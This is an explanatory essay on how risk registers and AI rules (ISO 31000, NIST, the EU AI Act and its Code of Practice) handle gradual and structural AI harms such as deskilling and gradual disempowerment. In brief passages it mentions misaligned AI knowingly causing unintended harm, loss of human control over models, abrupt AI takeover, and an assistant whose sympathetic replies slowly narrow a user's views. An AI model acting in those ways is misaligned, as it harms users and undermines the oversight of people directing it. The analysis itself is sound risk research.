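# Why event-based risk registers miss gradual and structural AI harms

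## Risk registers, events and gradual harms

A risk register is a table of what might go wrong for an organisation. For each risk, it lists how likely it is, how bad it would be, who is responsible for it and what that person is doing about it. Hospitals, banks, government departments and software companies keep them. Registers are part of a wider practice called enterprise risk management (ERM), in which an organisation's leaders manage all its significant risks together instead of leaving each department to manage its own. Registers suit events that happen on a particular day, such as a fire or a data breach. But some of the harms that people attribute to AI develop gradually, and nobody can say exactly when they occurred. Doctors who work with diagnostic software for years may slowly get worse at working without it, and a firm may find that its staff can no longer do the accounts by hand.

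### One row, from start to finish

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, describes how an enterprise combines its risk registers. Each system or department keeps its own register. Managers convert the entries to common scales and merge them into a register for the whole enterprise. Senior leaders then draw up a short ranked list, called the risk profile, and compare it with their risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to take. A board therefore mostly sees risks that someone lower down has already been able to write as a register entry.

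The row below follows an entry in their sample enterprise register. It describes an ordinary event at a fictional company, in which an outsider gains access to the company's data by tricking employees ("social engineering"), usually with phishing emails.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 3 |
| Priority | 1 (of 10) |
| Risk description | Social engineering attack on staff leads to a breach or loss |
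| Category | Operational |
| Financial impact | Medium for operating costs, low for capital costs |
| Reputational impact | High |
| Impact on mission | Medium |
| Likelihood | High |
| Exposure rating | High |
| Response | Update security training; start a phishing training service; update email security products |
| Owner | Chief information security officer |
| Status | Open |

Such a row passes through five steps: identification, scoring, ownership, treatment and review. Quinn and colleagues divide the same cycle into six, starting with a look at the organisation's surroundings. Identification means writing the risk down as a scenario that someone can analyse. Their example of a bad entry is "I'm worried about floods". A good entry describes how a hurricane causes a storm surge, which floods a data centre, damages file servers and leads to lost revenue. In scoring, staff estimate a likelihood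 and an impact, in words or numbers, and combine them into an exposure rating that helps set the row's priority. They need to use the same time frame for every likelihood so that the rows can be compared.

The risk's owner, here the chief information security officer, is accountable for keeping it within agreed limits. The owner can treat the risk by accepting it, transferring part of it (for example, by buying insurance), mitigating it, or avoiding it by giving up the activity. The three measures in the phishing row are all mitigation.

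At review, people return to the row, check whether the scores still hold, and perhaps close it. The sample table has a status column but no review date, because Quinn and colleagues put the date of the next assessment in a separate, longer record for each row. They say an organisation can release money set aside for a risk once the risk has shrunk to an acceptable level or "the time for the risk to occur has passed". The second condition shows that they usually have in mind an event that could happen only within a limited period.

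Registers can include slow processes as well as sudden events. The same sample register has a row for retiring staff who leave the organisation short of people, and another in which a failure to innovate erodes market share. The market share row, which ranks ninth out of ten, is strange to score, though. Its likelihood is "medium", but market share is nearly always moving up or down, and the row doesn't specify how much erosion would count or by when.

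### The triplet behind the row

The core of the row matches a definition of risk that two analysts proposed more than forty years ago, with nuclear reactors much on their minds. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, held that anyone who wants to know the risk of a course of action is really after the answers to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each full answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

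R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A register row follows this almost column for column. The description is s, the likelihood is p and the impact is x. In the phishing row, x has several parts (money, reputation, mission), which Kaplan and Garrick allowed for by letting damage be a list of quantities. The whole register is the set R, and managers have added columns for owner, response and status so that somebody acts on it.

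Many registers multiply probability by consequence to score a risk. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk this way, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. In another of the NIST samples, a computer stolen from reception has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, which gives an exposure of 7.5%. A scenario with a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.75 would get the same score, though few boards would want to treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead sorted the scenarios by damage, added up the probabilities from the worst end, and plotted the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Quinn and colleagues also include such a curve, for a fictional organisation with a roughly 38% chance of losing $5 million or more each year.

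Critics of a reactor safety study had complained that any list of scenarios is finite, while the things that can go wrong are not. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability like any other. They pointed out that analysts always have some evidence for this estimate, because scenarios of this kind would already be on the list if they had occurred. That reasoning works for burst pipes, which people notice, but is much weaker for a harm that could be well under way without anyone noticing.

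Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later made the role of events more explicit. An analyst should begin by describing the "as planned" scenario, S₀, which Kaplan drew as a path through the possible states of the system. The things that can go wrong then branch out like a tree from an "initiating event". Likelihood can be a frequency if the situation repeats, a degree of confidence if it is a one-off like a mission to Mars, or a spread of confidence over an unknown frequency. All three require something that either happens or doesn't. Kaplan let the damage vary over time, so the scheme can cover slow consequences, such as those that unfold for decades after a reactor accident. It is harder to apply to a system that drifts away from S₀ a little every week, because there is no obvious point at which to start the tree.

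British civil servants use much the same form under *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the guidance for UK government departments, usually stating a risk as causes, an event and consequences. In one of its worked examples, poor management of supplier relationships is a cause, a failure to plan for the collapse of a supplier is the event, and a breakdown in service is a consequence. Civil servants then rate how likely the risk is to occur and how bad the consequences would be "should the event happen". The international standard ISO 31000, as reproduced in *Event*, a glossary entry from the European railway agency ERA, also counts a change in a set of circumstances as an event. The narrower everyday sense, an occurrence that one can date and count, is more useful for telling the two kinds of harm apart. A company can count its data breaches since January, but it can't count losses of skill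 in the same way.

### Gradual harm and structural harm

A gradual harm builds up over many small steps, none of which would count as an incident. A structural harm arises from the interaction of many actors, and no single actor could have prevented it by acting differently. The two are easy to confuse because the most discussed examples, such as the erosion of privacy, are both gradual and structural.

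The idea of structural risk from AI owes much to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed that both categories focus on the last link in the causal chain, where a single agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, could have made harm much less likely by behaving better. They proposed adding a structural perspective for situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but still debated reading, the interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody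 misused them. They compared the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

The avalanche also shows the difference between a slow cause and a gradual harm. Snow may take all winter to pile up, but it harms the people below within a minute, on a date that will appear in the records. A gradual harm can occur without any single moment that could be dated this way.

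Structural risk is less clearly a category of its own. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best case study is a 2018 collision in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person. The car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. So an accident can have structural causes. A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, grants that a separate category defined by the importance of such causes would have vague boundaries. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a structural problem, in the everyday sense, as one where no specific person or organisation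 was in the wrong. The definition above is stricter than a general concern with incentives. Under that definition, the Uber death was not a structural harm, whatever pressures the engineers were under, because they could have left the brake on.

With time on one side and the number of actors on the other, there are four combinations.

| | One actor could have prevented it | Many actors, none of whom could have |
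|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone | AI makes hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, and in a crisis rival nuclear states escalate early for fear of losing them |
| **Gradual** | A hospital unit adopts diagnostic AI and its doctors slowly lose the ability to work without it | Firms and agencies each collect a little more data because AI makes it pay, and privacy wears away |

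Zwetsloot and Dafoe supply three of these examples. The hospital unit differs from the others and is the fairest test of a register. When privacy erodes across a whole economy, a company can reasonably argue that the problem is too big for its risk table, since no owner inside the company could treat it. A hospital can't make that argument about its own doctors, because it employs them, bought the software, and could measure their skill and change how they work. If the register still omits the harm, the number of actors cannot be the reason.

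### Stocks, flows and an endoscopy unit

Gradual harms are easier to describe with two terms from the study of dynamic systems. A stock is a quantity that exists at a given moment. A flow is the rate at which something adds to the stock or drains it. In a bathtub the water is the stock, in litres, and the tap and the plughole are flows, in litres per minute. The arithmetic is short:

stock later = stock now + (inflow − outflow) × time

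A bath holds 150 litres of water. Its tap adds 8 litres a minute and its drain removes 10, so after twenty minutes it holds 110 litres. Nothing has burst or overflowed, so a log of plumbing incidents would be empty. If the owner then opens the tap to 9 litres a minute, the inflow improves but the level keeps dropping, only more slowly. People who watch a flow can easily believe that things are getting better while the stock runs down.

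Skill behaves like a stock. Practice and training add to it, while forgetting and the departure of experienced staff drain it. Three of the harms that people attribute to AI fit this description:

- Deskilling is the loss of a person's or group's ability to do a task without AI.
- Dependence is reliance on AI that has become costly or impossible to reverse.
- Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation.

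The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who contrast it with the more familiar scenario of an abrupt AI takeover in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The hypothesis is contested, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is one critique. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a mechanism that matters at much smaller scales. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it, so fewer people may acquire the skill even before AI replaces any workers.

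A hypothetical endoscopy unit illustrates the slow version. Its doctors examine patients' bowels with a camera, looking for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The unit adopts AI software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. An index measures how well the doctors find polyps with the software off. The index is 90 on the day of adoption, and if it falls below 78, care without the AI is unsafe. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

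The unit thus starts with a margin of 12 points. The index is the stock, which rises when doctors do examinations unaided and falls as old habits of searching fade and as newcomers arrive who have only worked with the marks on the screen. While the software runs, patients may get good care whether the index is at 90, 80 or even 77. The threshold starts to matter when the software fails or the hospital loses access to it, and by then the doctors may have been below 78 for months.

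## How standards and AI rules define risk

The main risk standards do not require a risk to be an event that someone could date. Some come close, but others readily allow for slow change, and the organisations that use them mostly leave it out of their registers. If the standards did require such an event, the hospital could leave its doctors' fading skill off the register and correctly claim to have followed the rules.

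### ISO 31000 and COSO

ISO, the international standards body, wrote ISO 31000 as guidance for organisations of any kind. The current edition, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is any deviation from what people expected. ISO mentions events only in a note to the definition, where it adds that people usually express risk in terms of its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood.

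ISO also defines an event loosely, to include a "change of a particular set of circumstances" and even something expected that does not happen. A consequence is the outcome of an event, and may escalate through "cascading and cumulative effects".

The endoscopy unit fits these definitions fairly easily. The objective is safe care, whether or not the software is running. The fall in the doctors' unaided skill from 90 towards 78 is a change in circumstances. A manager could also describe the event as an absence, because the doctors no longer do the unaided examinations that would have kept them in practice. The software is the source of the risk.

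ISO's scheme still fits gradual harms awkwardly. It places an event before its consequences, but in a gradual harm the change and the damage are largely the same process. The manager can call the loss of skill the event and the polyps missed during a software outage the consequence, but then the row is partly about outages. Circumstances in a hospital also change all the time, so under a definition that covers any change, the manager can write the row but has no particular reason to.

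COSO, a group of American accounting and auditing associations, uses "event" in a sense closer to the everyday one. Its 2017 framework, *Enterprise Risk Management: Integrating with Strategy and Performance*, defines risk as the possibility that events will occur and affect an organisation's strategy and objectives, and an event as an occurrence or set of occurrences. A thousand examinations with the software switched on could perhaps be a set of occurrences, so the definition doesn't strictly exclude gradual harm, but only a manager who already wanted to include such harm would read it that way.

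### NIST's definition and its exception

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, includes the event in its definition of risk, whereas ISO 31000 mentions it only in a note. The chapter defines risk as a combination of "an event's probability of occurring" and the size of the event's consequences, even though it cites ISO 31000's looser version in the same passage. Two sentences later, in wording adapted from a US government circular, it broadens the trigger to a "circumstance or event". The paragraph can therefore be read as either including or excluding slow changes.

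The rest of the chapter is more useful for gradual harms. NIST warns that some risks may be latent when measured and may increase as AI systems adapt and evolve. It adds that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly is no evidence that the risk is low. It also calls for a human baseline wherever AI is meant to assist or replace people, but admits that one is hard to establish systematically. NIST's baseline is for comparing AI with humans, while the hospital would need to compare its doctors now with the same doctors before the software arrived.

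A year later, NIST's companion document on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), repeated the definition almost word for word. It then lists the ways in which these risks vary, including over time, since they "may materialize abruptly or across extended periods". Its example of a slow risk is the long-term effect of disinformation on public trust in institutions. Each false story reduces that trust a little, so it is hard to see which event's probability an analyst should estimate.

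NIST also recognised risks to a whole "ecosystem", beyond any single organisation, such as effects on labour markets. It included over-reliance among the problems that can arise when people work with AI. Its staff clearly knew about slow harms but did not change the definition, most likely because the companion document is a "profile", which applies an existing framework to a particular technology, and it kept that framework's definition.

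Another difficulty, according to a footnote in the profile, is that any notion of harm presumes a baseline for comparison. NIST therefore chose examples of biased systems that leave a person worse off than they would have been without any AI. This test gives a mixed result for the endoscopy unit, where patients may be better off than without AI for as long as the software works, but the doctors' own skill has fallen.

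ISO is revising its *Risk management* standard and took comments on a committee draft of the third edition until 1 March 2026. The ISO committee in charge also has a working group on societal risk management. In February 2026, ISO registered a project for a new standard, ISO 31011, whose scope includes risks faced by society as a whole, such as climate change. Slow harms might fit more naturally in that standard, although ISO plans it as general guidance without requirements or specific tools.

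NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to the framework's web page, but no public draft seems to have appeared yet. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change, none of which affects the framework's definition of risk. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for practitioners, NIST will remove certain language and keep the framework's four core functions. If NIST makes the same cuts to its generative AI profile, the profile may lose its best example of a slow harm.

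### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tried to standardise the terms used for AI incidents in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). It defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

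Under these definitions, the endoscopy unit has a hazard as soon as its doctors' skill is low enough for an outage to endanger patients, even if no cancer has been missed. But lost skill is not itself one of the listed harms, so it counts only because of the harm it might cause.

The EU's AI Act has a narrower term, "serious incident", for what companies must report. It means an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several outcomes, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Deskilling fits this definition poorly, since the software may be doing exactly what the hospital bought it to do.

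The Act's definition of risk accommodates gradual harms much more easily than ISO's. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) summarises the Act's definition as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Unlike in ISO's definition, no separate event has to come first. If a doctor's loss of skill is a harm, an analyst only has to ask how likely it is and how bad it would be. The definition doesn't settle how to score the likelihood of a harm that is already under way.

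### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Systemic risk usually means the risk that a whole system fails, rather than one of its parts. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea to finance, where a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott has essentially this meaning and doesn't require an initial event. The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz later tied the term to "an event that ignites a series of successive losses".

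The AI Act uses the term for something more particular, with three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
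- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the products that other companies build on a model.

The definition doesn't mention speed or require an event, and it broadly includes harm to "society as a whole". But slow harms have trouble meeting its first condition, that a risk be "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues considered three readings of "specific". The strictest excludes a type of risk if older models pose it at all. The loosest requires only that the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if lesser models have it too. Under the middle reading, the risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Hacker and colleagues would have preferred a more open rule, but concluded that the middle reading prevails.

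The endoscopy software fails this test because it is a narrow tool, not a general-purpose model. A harder case would be a generation of lawyers who never learn to draft a contract because a chatbot does it for them. If last year's chatbot would have had nearly the same effect, then the risk, however large, is not specific to frontier models.

Hacker and colleagues also describe a "moving target problem". When better models appear, older ones are no longer among the most advanced and can lose their classification, although people still use them and the risks are the same. This problem is worse for slow harms than for sudden ones. A cyberattack will usually be over before the model behind it is out of date, but the lawyers' lost practice would build up over many generations of models, and much of it might come from models that had lost their classification.

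### The Code of Practice

Companies that make the most advanced models can comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations.

A company that signs the Code identifies systemic risks by two routes. One begins with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples include public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company draws up a list, considers the nature and sources of each risk, and works out which ones are systemic. The other route involves no such judgement. Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

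- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Gradual disempowerment could easily fall under the broad list of risks, since it concerns the economy and democratic processes. "Loss of control" would not necessarily cover it, because the drafters use that term for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Firms and governments could in principle keep every model under control in this sense while most citizens lost their influence. Hacker and colleagues noticed a similar gap for fundamental rights, which are on the broad list but not among the four specified risks. They doubt that companies will give much attention to risks that are only on the broad list, which is also where gradual harms fall.

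Appendix 1.2.2 lists six "contributing characteristics" to help companies judge the nature of a risk. The table applies them to a sudden risk and to gradual disempowerment. The answers are rough judgements, and those for gradual disempowerment assume that the hypothesis is right.

| Characteristic | Large AI-enabled cyberattack | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with model capabilities | Yes | Yes |
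| Grows with the model's reach | Partly | Yes |
| High velocity: can materialise rapidly | Yes | No |
| Compounding or cascading | Often | Yes |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Sometimes | Yes |
| Asymmetric: a few actors or events can trigger it | Yes | No |

Two of the six characteristics, velocity and asymmetry, favour sudden harms. Compounding and irreversibility apply to gradual harms at least as well as to sudden ones, so the list as a whole is less skewed towards sudden harms than "high velocity" alone would suggest. A risk can also qualify without having all six characteristics, because the essential conditions are those in the Act. The drafters worried that a fast risk could outpace the measures against it. A slow risk can also escape those measures if nobody notices it in time to start them, but the list does not include being hard to notice as a characteristic.

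The next steps look more like an ordinary register. The company writes scenarios for each systemic risk, then estimates the probability and severity of harm, the same three elements as in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. It may express the result as a matrix entry, such as "unlikely" probability and "high" severity, or as a probability range in percent and a damage range in euros.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company normally sets tiers based on what the model can do. Such tiers make sense for biological weapons, since a model that knows little biology can't help an attacker much. But they are a poor guide to skill loss, which depends heavily on how much people rely on the model and could continue for years while the model stayed the same. For risks outside the four specified ones, a company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so here too the Code permits a better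 method without directing companies to it.

The reporting rules are built around incidents. A company must record when a serious incident began and ended, or its best estimate of those dates, and the chain of events that led to it. It must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or within 15 days if the model was involved in serious harm to someone's health. Allowing approximate dates helps when it's unclear when an incident began, but doesn't help much with harm that builds up without one.

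The Code requires companies to monitor a model after release, which could help them detect gradual harm. The suggested methods include user feedback, regular talks with affected groups and support for independent research on the model's effects. A company could use these to track its customers' dependence on the model over several years. But the stated purpose of monitoring is to find out whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable, so a company that never listed dependence as a systemic risk would have little reason to look for it.

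### The Digital Services Act

The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" quite differently in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Act gives no single definition of the term, but it requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess four groups of risk: illegal content, fundamental rights, civic life (including elections and public security), and a mixed group that includes gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors. The mixed group also covers serious physical and mental harms such as behavioural addiction, which is a clear example of gradual harm because no one can date when it began.

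Hacker and colleagues think that this older law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A large platform has duties whether or not its technology is the most advanced, and nobody has to show an effect on the EU market. The law also suits gradual harms better, because a list of harms can include addiction without specifying how it comes about. Critics object that without a core definition, the meaning of "systemic risk" is open to political pressure and to negotiation by the platforms. This is a real drawback, because diffuse harms most need a settled answer, and a company can argue for a long time about whether such a harm is "systemic".

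The law's preamble also emphasises "rapid and wide" spread, which Hacker and colleagues treat as the framework for analysing the listed risks. The law covers AI only where a large platform or search engine has built it in, so the endoscopy unit is again outside the rules.

Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria: how large the harm is, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex connections make it hard to predict or contain. Speed is not among them, so a slow decline across a whole profession could score highly. Their account of how AI causes such harm is less consistent in covering gradual change. Where the cause is one widely used model or several similar ones, they describe failures that spread. Where AI is part of a platform or a public institution, they also include feedback loops and entrenched patterns, such as recommendation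 systems that erode public debate by working as designed.

### Google DeepMind's choice of risks

Companies also decide for themselves which risks to work on. In April 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind set out the company's strategy for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match skilled people at a wide range of tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divided the risks into four areas:

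- misuse, where a user deliberately has the AI cause harm;
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend;
- mistakes, where the AI causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, where many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no change to a single one of them would have prevented the harm.

They focused on misuse and misalignment, and left out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them unlikely. They left out structural risks, which they called "a much bigger category", because each risk often needs its own approach and because an AI developer can do less about them, since the remedies often involve new norms or institutions. They added that some of their technical work would still help with structural risks, since a government can regulate how models behave only if someone knows how to make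 models behave that way.

This division of labour is reasonable for a paper on technical methods, and it doesn't depend on whether a harm is fast or slow. The assumption about events appears where Shah and colleagues define the severe harms that the strategy is meant to prevent as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". A slow loss of human influence could be just as consequential without being an incident.

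The harm in the endoscopy unit is far too small to count as severe, but it is a useful test of the four areas. Nobody is misusing the software, and the software isn't working against its developer. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, but here every mark on the screen may be correct. The harm isn't structural, because the hospital could have prevented it alone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas are not exhaustive, and gradual harm within a single organisation seems to be one of the harms they don't cover.

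### Wording and practice

Of the texts above, COSO's and NIST's include an event in the definition of risk, while ISO's definition, the AI Act's definition and the Digital Services Act's list do not. Wording is probably not the main obstacle to handling gradual harms, because the guidance shows little sign that organisations following the texts without an event handle them noticeably better. Under the Orange Book, British civil servants usually name an event when they state a risk, although ISO's definition does not require one. Signatories of the EU's Code start from a definition of risk that doesn't mention an event, but they still end up with scenarios, matrices and incident deadlines.

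The public working group behind NIST's 2024 generative AI profile focused on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, and most of the profile's suggested actions follow from these four topics. A hospital could test a system before deployment and disclose every incident, yet never learn that its doctors were losing their skill, because the loss starts after the tests and produces no incident to disclose.

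The newest American documents take the same approach. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, again has organisations feed their risk registers into the enterprise risk profile. NIST explains in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) that this lets them describe "risk scenarios" in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare technology risks with others. The draft, open for comment until 7 December 2026, covers AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, summarises a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The harms it names come from attacks on AI systems and from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". These are close to the categories of accident and misuse that Zwetsloot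 and Dafoe found too narrow in 2019.

The assumption that risks are events comes mostly from how organisations keep their registers, though the wording of COSO and NIST reinforces it. A better definition from NIST would remove one excuse for recording only events, but it would probably change few registers by itself, because managers would still have to fill in the same columns. The evidence for this is indirect, since standards and guidance show only how organisations are supposed to describe their risks. Some hospitals may already list gradual loss of skill as a risk, but finding out how many would take a survey of real registers.

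## Where a gradual harm drops out of the register

Suppose the hospital with the endoscopy unit keeps an ordinary risk register and reviews it every quarter. When the unit adopted the AI software, its doctors' unaided skill scored 90 on the index, and it has fallen by 0.75 points a quarter since. After five years it is at 75, three points below the minimum for safe care without the AI. The harm can drop out of the register at any of the five steps, even if a manager has kept it in through the earlier ones.

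### Identification: nothing has happened

The most obvious reason to add a row to the register is that something has gone wrong. Here nothing has gone wrong, since the software marks the polyps, the doctors remove them and the patients go home.

The hospital also collects incident reports, but these may never reveal the decline, as the case of the arthritis drug rofecoxib suggests. Merck sold the drug as Vioxx for more than five years, then withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) called this the largest withdrawal of a prescription drug in history. Each heart attack was a distinct event with a date and a medical record. But heart attacks are common even without the drug, and as Berman (2021) points out, a common event is harder to link to a single drug than a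 rare one.

In an invented example, 100,000 people take a drug for a year. One of them would have had liver failure anyway, and the drug causes nine more cases. Doctors almost never see liver failure, so they report these ten cases. The drug also causes 300 heart attacks, on top of the 1,000 that would have happened anyway. This is far more harm, but a doctor with 100 of these patients sees on average 1.3 heart attacks a year instead of 1, and has no special reason to report any of them. To find the extra 300, someone has to compare these patients with similar people who didn't take the drug. For this reason, Psaty (2004) called for large, long-term trials early in the approval process, in testimony to the US Senate about Vioxx.

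One more missed polyp, like one more heart attack, proves nothing, because even good doctors miss some. It may also take years to become a cancer that anybody notices. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a US system for reporting harmful AI events and acknowledges two related limits. Reports can't show how large a risk is without data on how often people use the system, and they depend on people recognising a reportable event when they see one.

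There is still a good case for collecting incident reports. Gailmard and colleagues expect them to reveal some patterns of degradation that appear only after repeated use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used reports from the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI causes harm. It also found that harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capability, which matters to regulators who base rules on capability. But researchers who start from incident reports can find only the mechanisms that led somebody to report an incident.

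The manager could think about slow harms without waiting for an incident, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper, gives reasons to expect people to neglect them. It uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the underestimation of harms that depend on a history of AI use, when safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. One reason is that a slow change in someone's confidence leaves less clear evidence than a dangerous answer, which can be copied and inspected. Causes are also hard to separate, since a person who grows isolated while using a chatbot may be isolated because of it, or may use it because of the isolation. Slow harms are harder to measure too, because the researcher has to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

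Li and colleagues' main illustration is a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and acceptable, but over many sessions the assistant may make it harder for the user to consider any other view. They present this as a scenario to investigate, without claiming that it is common, and they do not rank slow harms above existential threats. They did not measure how often safety teams overlook slow harms or how large those harms are. They use research on social media as a guide to what to look for in chatbots, where the effects could differ. Their thesis is therefore a plausible hypothesis about what people overlook. Even without further data, it follows logically that a tester who finds no unacceptable answer in a sample has learned little about years of use.

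### Scoring: twenty minor losses

Suppose the manager adds the row "Doctors lose the ability to find polyps without AI" anyway. The next column is likelihood, which the manager could read in three ways. The likelihood that skill will fall this quarter is close to 100%, since it is already falling, but one quarter's fall is tiny. The likelihood that the index will drop below 78 within a year is close to zero at first and close to 100% later. The likelihood that a patient will die because the software fails and a doctor misses a cancer is small, but the consequence is grave. Each reading is defensible, and each would put the row in a different part of the table.

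People at a quarterly review naturally think about the harm done in that quarter, so a gradual harm can look certain but minor. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) shows how a risk matrix can rate such a harm. In its scales, adapted from the British health service, the top frequency band includes anything that will "undoubtedly happen", and the bottom severity band covers injuries that need little or no treatment. Vatanpour and colleagues placed a virus that does very little harm, and that 30% of blood donors carried, in both of these bands. This gave it a green rating, meaning that standard controls were enough.

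The hospital calls its lowest severity band "minor", and the row gets that score at every review.

| Review | Index | Points lost since last review | Score | Points lost since adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.25 | 0.75 | Minor | 0.75 |
| 4 | 87 | 0.75 | Minor | 3 |
| 12 | 81 | 0.75 | Minor | 9 |
| 16 | 78 | 0.75 | Minor | 12 |
| 17 | 77.25 | 0.75 | Minor | 12.75 |
| 20 | 75 | 0.75 | Minor | 15 |

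Twenty losses of 0.75 points add up to 15 points. If the doctors had lost all 15 overnight, perhaps because the most experienced ones had resigned together, the manager would surely have called it major. Review 17 gets the same score as review 1, even though the unit has just become unsafe without its software. The mistake is comparing each quarter only with the one before. Ecologists call a version of this the shifting baseline.

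The manager can't fix this by adding up the scores. ISO, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, says one limitation of risk matrices is that users cannot aggregate risks, so a low risk that turns up many times never counts as a medium one.

A risk matrix is the grid in which staff look up a rating from a likelihood and a severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that the grid can mislead people even when they know both numbers. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because it gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. It can even reverse their order. In a version of Cox's example, severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 is high, and worse hazards are rarer:

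frequency = 0.75 − severity

A hazard with a severity of 0.1 then has a frequency of 0.65. It is rated medium because one of the two numbers is high, but frequency times severity is only 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.35 has a frequency of 0.40 and is rated low, although its product is 0.14, more than twice as large. Every medium hazard on this line has a smaller product than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random than following the ratings.

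Vatanpour and colleagues tested this with real data on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The worse infections were rarer, as Cox's argument requires, but the matrix did reasonably well. Infections rated medium carried larger risks than those rated low, although the risks within the low group differed by up to a factor of a thousand. To get a reversal, they had to generate four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that organisations should keep their matrices but not rely on them alone to make decisions. Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, accepts most of the critics' findings but objects that studying a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs is a poor way to predict real-world results.

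These are fair replies for hazards like infected blood, whose frequency someone can estimate. They help less with the endoscopy row, where the manager can't begin to use the grid because it isn't clear what to count.

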